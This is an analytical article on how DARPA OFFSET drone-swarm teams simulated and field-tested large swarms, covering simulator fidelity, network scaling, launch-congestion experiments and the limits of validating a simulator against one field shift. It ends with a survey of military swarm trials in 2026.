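RISE's own "high-fidelity" mode ran the same navigation and decision software as the real robots and fed it artificial camera, laser and position data from a video-game engine. However, it had no active physics. Each robot's body was a plain box that a controller moved as the software commanded. One computer could run about ten such agents, so 174 would have needed about 18 computers. Taranta's team considered it impractical to spread the work over many machines because they had no cloud computing and sometimes developed tactics in the field.

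They therefore built a simplified mode that ran more than 100 agents on one computer, sometimes faster than real time. It replaced the robots' software with a separate program that imitated the most common behaviours, and it used rough estimates for object detection and vehicle losses. If an operator ordered something the imitation could not do, the simulator could replace a simplified agent with a detailed one during the run.

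If an operator orders 30 drones to inspect one building, the simplified mode can show that the tactic sends them all down the same street or assigns two of them to the same window. It cannot show whether their avoidance software would deadlock in that street, because it doesn't run that software. The detailed mode can show a deadlock between a few drones, but one computer could simulate only 10 of the 30.

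| Simulator | Failures it could reveal | Failures it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| RISE, simplified | Duplicate tasks, crowded routes, plans that run out of vehicles | Errors and deadlocks in the robots' own software |
| RISE, high-fidelity | Software errors, standoffs among a few vehicles | Failures that need dozens of vehicles, effects of wind and momentum |
| RISE linked to a separate flight simulator | Errors in flight control | Most group failures, if only a few aircraft are simulated |

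Taranta's team used the last of these arrangements for a new fixed-wing aircraft and simulated two at a time.

Quick simulation was also useful during the exercises. At Fort Campbell the team decided that drones with low batteries should land near a chosen recovery point. They wrote the tactic, checked it in simulation within two hours and used it the same day with more than 70 aircraft. Such a check can catch obvious mistakes but not rare ones. Two full hours would have allowed 24 five-minute runs, one after another at real-time speed. Even if all 24 had succeeded, that result would be consistent with a failure in up to about 12% of missions.

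The simulation's model of Fort Campbell also lacked some of the trees there, so the operator drew no-go zones around them by hand before a mission. Searching that model could not have revealed collisions with the missing trees.

### The network that worked for tens of vehicles

RISE first used ordinary Wi-Fi, with every vehicle connected to fixed access points. Concrete buildings blocked the signal in large areas. The team then bought mesh radios, which let each vehicle relay messages for others, so two vehicles on opposite sides of a building may still communicate through a third.

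The standard messaging software worked for a few tens of vehicles. With more, too many radios tried to transmit at once and messages failed. The radios resent them, which added to the traffic until the network became practically unusable. This was an emergent failure, because each radio would have passed a test by itself.

Taranta and colleagues say the third exercise, at Camp Shelby, revealed how poorly their original network scaled, but they do not specify which of these faults appeared there. They later replaced the messaging software because its procedure for discovering other vehicles created too much traffic. The replacement uses multicast, which sends one message to a whole group. If 200 vehicles each reported their position once a second, sending a separate copy to every other vehicle would take 200 × 199 = 39,800 transmissions a second. Multicast would take 200, plus any relays.

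Neither of RISE's simulation modes was suited to finding this problem. The simplified mode did not run the robots' communication software. The detailed mode did, but it ran about ten agents per computer, and in the field those computers were connected by Ethernet cable, so a simulation could have included hundreds of agents without putting hundreds of radios on one channel. A network simulator like those used in co-simulation would have been a better test, if its radio model was accurate enough.

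CCAST kept a central design in which every vehicle connected to a mobile-phone base station. A program called the dispatcher received each vehicle's position and passed it to the others. Two drones side by side could therefore lose track of each other if a building blocked either one's connection to the base station. According to Taranta and colleagues, the CCAST team found that this increased the risk of collision.

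Both companies' designs make some errors less likely and others more serious. In RISE, vehicles bid for tasks but a single program assigns them, so the vehicles cannot compute conflicting assignments, as the three drones did after one lost bid. If that program fails, nobody can command the swarm. At Fort Benning, Heron Systems, one of the smaller companies in OFFSET, replaced the assigning program with a decentralised version that let vehicles out of contact with the operator receive tasks through other vehicles.

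The field exercises also showed how one vehicle's fault could create work for others. Most failed tasks began with a vehicle that could not determine its position or find a route. Another vehicle then had to take over. Taranta's team call this a cascade. If each attempt independently fails 20% of the time, 100 tasks need an average of 125 attempts. But if tall buildings distort GPS at one location, every replacement may fail there too, and a single task can use up several vehicles. A simulation that gives every vehicle its exact position would show neither effect.

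### Blocked drones in 1,600 simulated launches

Raytheon BBN's team extended AirSim, a simulator from Microsoft Research, to handle larger swarms and to mix real and virtual vehicles. In *Congestion Analysis for the DARPA OFFSET CCAST Swarm*, Brown and Adams (2023) used the extended simulator to study how to launch many drones from a small area without the drones getting in each other's way.

Surveying a building took five drones, one for each side and one for the roof. After take-off, each drone climbed to a randomly assigned height and looked for a clear route. If it found none, it hovered and restarted its planner every 10 seconds until it found one. Brown and Adams call each such wait a block. If the battery ran low first, the drone returned to its launch position. The planner's random choices help to break the standoffs that deadlock theory predicts, but waiting uses battery power, and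 the drones could fly for only 10 to 20 minutes.

CCAST's rules required at least 2 metres between drones, even though GPS errors could reach 5 metres. The launch area at Joint Base Lewis-McChord was a strip of road 170 metres by 7.5 metres, which under these rules would fit only 130 of the 240 vehicles the team wanted. The expected area at Fort Campbell would hold 206. Brown and Adams therefore tested whether wider spacing or launching in waves would reduce congestion.

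For the first site, they simulated 60 drones surveying 12 buildings. They varied three things:

- the spacing between drones: 2, 3, 4 or 5 metres
- the number of waves: 1, 2, 3, 4 or 6, launched 90 seconds apart
- the buildings: set A or set B

They ran each of the 40 combinations 20 times, for 800 trials, and continued each trial for 20 minutes after the last wave. For Fort Campbell, they ran another 800 trials using one set of buildings and two launch patterns. The 1,600 trials cover only 80 combinations but would take about 26 days on one machine at real-time speed.

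Most blocks occurred in or near the launch area, usually just after a wave took off. The effect of spacing depended on how Brown and Adams measured congestion:

| Site and buildings | Number of blocks with wider spacing | Total blocked time with wider spacing |
|---|---|---|
| Lewis-McChord, set A | No significant change | Fell |
| Lewis-McChord, set B | Rose | Fell |
| Fort Campbell | Rose | Fell |

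Launching in a few waves reduced blocked time, but adding more waves did not reduce it further. With set A, three waves produced the fewest blocks and two waves the least blocked time, while four or six waves were worse. With set B, blocked time fell up to three waves and then levelled off. At Fort Campbell, the number of waves had no significant effect on the number of blocks, but three waves gave less blocked time than one or six. Extra waves may not help because a late wave can meet drones that are already returning.

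Brown and Adams saw no major difference between the two sets of buildings that would explain these results, although set A included two buildings on opposite sides of the street near one end of the launch area. An engineer who tested only set A would have chosen two or three waves and concluded that more waves did harm. Running the same mission 20 times shows how much its results vary by chance, but not how much results differ from one mission to another.

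At Fort Campbell, the researchers also compared a square grid with staggered rows, which take up about 13% less depth at the same spacing. The staggered rows caused significantly more blocks and more blocked time, although the researchers had expected them to save space without adding congestion.

### Why fewer blocks can mean a worse jam

A badly stuck drone may be blocked only once, because it never gets free. With more space, it escapes from the launch area and meets other drones elsewhere, so it is blocked more often, but only briefly each time.

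The following example with invented numbers shows how the two measures can point in opposite directions. In each layout, 40 drones run into trouble:

| Layout | Blocks per drone | Length of each block | Total blocks | Total blocked time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tight | 1 | 5 minutes | 40 | 200 minutes |
| Wide | 3 | 20 seconds | 120 | 40 minutes |

A search that used the number of blocks as its failure score would favour the wide layout and move away from the serious jam, because each drone in a complete deadlock would add only one to the score. Brown and Adams found a similar effect in their maps of where blocks occurred. In the worst layouts, the town beyond the launch area looked less congested because fewer drones had reached it.

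The block count also depends on an arbitrary threshold, because Brown and Adams merged blocks less than 10 seconds apart. A drone that gets free for 9 seconds before stopping again has one block, but it would have two if it got free for 11 seconds. Total blocked time is nearly the same in both cases, which is another reason to prefer it.

But total blocked time doesn't distinguish many short waits from one long one. It is 20 minutes whether sixty drones each wait 20 seconds, which is a brief delay, or one drone waits 20 minutes, which may use up its battery and leave a building unsurveyed. A drone that gives up and lands stops adding to the total, even though its task has failed. It would be useful for a search to also measure the longest single block and the number of unfinished surveys. Counting unfinished surveys would reveal a livelock, which blocked time would miss.

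### One shift in the field, twenty in simulation

Brown and Adams compared the simulator with real flights at Fort Campbell, using the shift of 16 November 2021. CCAST had staged 91 vehicles for that shift, 81 of them aircraft. Seventy-four of the 91 deployed, many of them more than once. Other shifts were harder to use because gusts reached 29 miles an hour on 17 November and the logs from joint shifts mixed CCAST's vehicles with Northrop Grumman's.

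After the exercise, Brown and Adams entered the drones' actual starting positions and mission plan into the simulator and ran it 20 times. They compared an hour of each run with the first hour of the shift.

| New blocks | Field, one shift | Simulation, average of 20 runs | Standard deviation between simulated runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start of the mission | 31 | 38 | 9.4 |
| Lasting up to 30 seconds | 195 | 203 | 23.6 |
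| Lasting 30 seconds to 1 minute | 46 | 17 | 3.2 |

The field and simulated results agree well in the first two rows. The field result of 31 is less than one standard deviation below the simulated average. In the third row, the field figure is almost three times the simulated one and about nine standard deviations above it, which is too large a gap to be explained by chance variation between simulated runs. The simulator predicted the number of short waits well but greatly underestimated the number of longer ones.

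Brown and Adams summarise the match with correlations, which are 1 when two sets of numbers rise and fall in exact proportion and 0 when they have no linear relationship. The correlation between field and simulation was 0.82 for the number of new blocks in each minute and 0.996 for the number of blocks in each band of duration.

The second figure overstates the agreement because it does not reflect the gap in the table. The published statistics imply that Brown and Adams used 21 bands, and nearly all blocks fell into the shortest ones. If two of the bands contain the figures from the table and the other 19 are empty, the correlation is 0.99, despite the threefold difference in the longer band. One band with very many blocks in both the exercises and the simulations is enough to produce a high correlation. Correlation also ignores scale, so a simulator that predicted twice as many blocks in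 every band would score the same.

The figure of 0.82 is more informative, though it has a similar weakness. The mission plan launched as many drones as possible at once, so both the field and the simulation had a burst of blocks at the start. Almost any simulator that launched the drones together would reproduce that burst. The number of orders in each minute is a simpler predictor, and in the field its correlation with the number of new blocks was only 0.45. The simulator did better, but this comparison overstates its advantage because one order could send drones to several buildings.

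### How much the comparison validates

Brown and Adams hypothesized that the field exercises and simulations would show similar patterns, and they call this hypothesis "partially supported". Their caution is justified because the real mission differed from the simulated one in several ways.

The simulator had no adversary. In the field, simulated weapons disabled many drones in the first 15 minutes, and these drones flew back to the launch area. At one heavily defended building, the simulator predicted many blocks but none occurred, because the real drones were disabled before they could crowd around it.

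The simulator also left out the human commander's interventions, so its drones received no new orders after the start. During the field shift, the commander nudged stuck drones to new heights, cancelled tactics and issued new ones. After about 15 minutes, the team used a mobile medic to revive the disabled drones, the crew changed batteries, and the commander sent the swarm out again. New blocks followed, then more when the next phase began at 54 minutes.

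These omissions make the similar totals weaker evidence that the simulator was accurate. In the field, 241 blocks lasted a minute or less, compared with an average of 220 in simulation. Errors in opposite directions may have partly cancelled out, because the field total includes blocks from launches that were not simulated, and the simulated total includes blocks from drones that would have been disabled in the field.

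Replaying the commander's recorded orders in the simulator would remove only part of this difference. An order to launch ten more drones would still make sense in a new run, but nudging drone 12 would not help if a different drone were stuck. The simulator would also need a model of how a commander reacts.

The real swarm included several types of drone, but the simulator also used the same vehicle dynamics for every type, so Brown and Adams represented them all with one model. The simulation could therefore miss blocks that occur when a fast drone catches up with a slower one. The study does not show whether differences between drone types contributed to the longer waits in the field.

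One shift is not enough to show how much the field result would vary. If it varied as much as the simulated result, a single count of 31 at the start would be compatible with a long-run average anywhere from about 13 to 49, so a simulator that was wrong by a third could still appear to match.

The comparison also used a simulation run after the exercise. Brown and Adams had studied Fort Campbell beforehand, but with a compact launch area. The actual area was about the same size but consisted mainly of a long, narrow stretch of road, so they reran the simulation with the real positions. This is a fair way to test the model of the drones, but it does not test how well engineers can predict a mission before they know how it will start.

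The field exercise did not compare different spacings or numbers of waves under the same conditions, so the launch study's finding that 4 or 5 metres between drones reduces blocked time is still supported only by simulation. The exercise's evidence that blocks cluster around launches does support using the simulator to look for crowded places.

CCAST's phone network had no outages on the day of the chosen shift. This gave Brown and Adams complete logs, but it means the match doesn't show what the simulator would predict when drones lose contact behind a building. The study also measured blocked routes, not collisions, so it cannot show whether the simulator would predict a crash.

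Virtual drones limit what an exercise can show about larger swarms. CCAST could fly real and virtual drones in one mission, which helps an operator practise commanding a large swarm, and DARPA listed this ability among the programme's advances. But CCAST's virtual drones did not block real ones or become blocked themselves. If engineers added 169 virtual drones to 81 real ones, the swarm of 250 would have 31,125 pairs of drones, but only the 3,240 pairs of real drones, about 10%, could get in each other's way. An exercise with this swarm would test the operator's workload with all 250 drones, but would test congestion among only the 81 real ones. Brown and Adams were right to remove the virtual drones' tasks before making their comparison.

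The comparison is reasonable evidence that CCAST's simulator can show where and when a mass launch will become congested. It is weak evidence that the simulator can show how long drones will remain stuck, and almost no evidence that it can show failures that depend on radio loss or an opponent.

### Swarm trials in 2026

Military trials of coordinated drones continued in 2026 on several continents. *Leonardo and Baykar complete first K-SWARM live flight tests in Türkiye* (Singsit, 2026) reports the first phase of flights in a programme to coordinate crewed and uncrewed aircraft. Aviation Week's *Thales Readies Drone Swarming System In Trials* describes flight trials of SwarmMaster, which is meant to let one operator control a group of drones.

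Land forces also ran trials. In July, nearly 10,000 troops from the United States and four allies tested drones, autonomous vehicles and electronic warfare equipment in California's Mojave Desert (Hürriyet Daily News, *10,000 troops test drones, AI in Mojave exercise*). Because the exercise included both drones and radio interference, it could provide valuable data on lost messages, although it was a general test of more than 90 technologies, not specifically a swarm trial. In November, the US Army combined coordinated drone strikes with uncrewed ground vehicles and missiles in a live-fire demonstration in Germany (Singsit (2026), *US Army tests drone swarms and armed ground vehicles in Germany*).

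DefenseScoop's *U.S. military says it conducted the first kinetic drone swarm* (2026) gives a more detailed account of a small demonstration at Camp Blanding, Florida, on 8 January. Officials describe it as the first swarm attack with live explosives on American soil. A small group of troops launched four drones of three types, and a single operator commanded them. One drone led the other three towards a column of inflatable tanks, and the targets exploded at almost the same time.

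The demonstration shows that different types of drone can share a communication system and carry out a coordinated attack, but not how reliably they can do so. Even a system that failed half the time would have a 50% chance of succeeding in a single public demonstration. DefenseScoop's account does not include the number of attempts, failed launches, missed targets or lost messages, and the official it quotes did not explain whether or how the drones used AI.

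The account also omits what happens if the lead drone fails or sends the others a wrong position. With four drones and one leader, this is the most obvious way for one fault to make the whole group fail. Engineers could test for it without explosives by disabling the leader at different moments or delaying its messages, first in simulation and then in flight.

Nathan Ecelbarger of the US National Drone Association, which helped run the demonstration, expects commanders eventually to face swarms of hundreds or more. He told DefenseScoop that how to use them "won't be solved on paper or powerpoint" and would need live trials. He said restrictions had prevented this kind of testing at many US military sites. If live trials remain scarce, the armed forces will depend more on simulation for large swarms. Organisers could then make each trial more useful by recording failures in enough detail to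 check the simulator against them.
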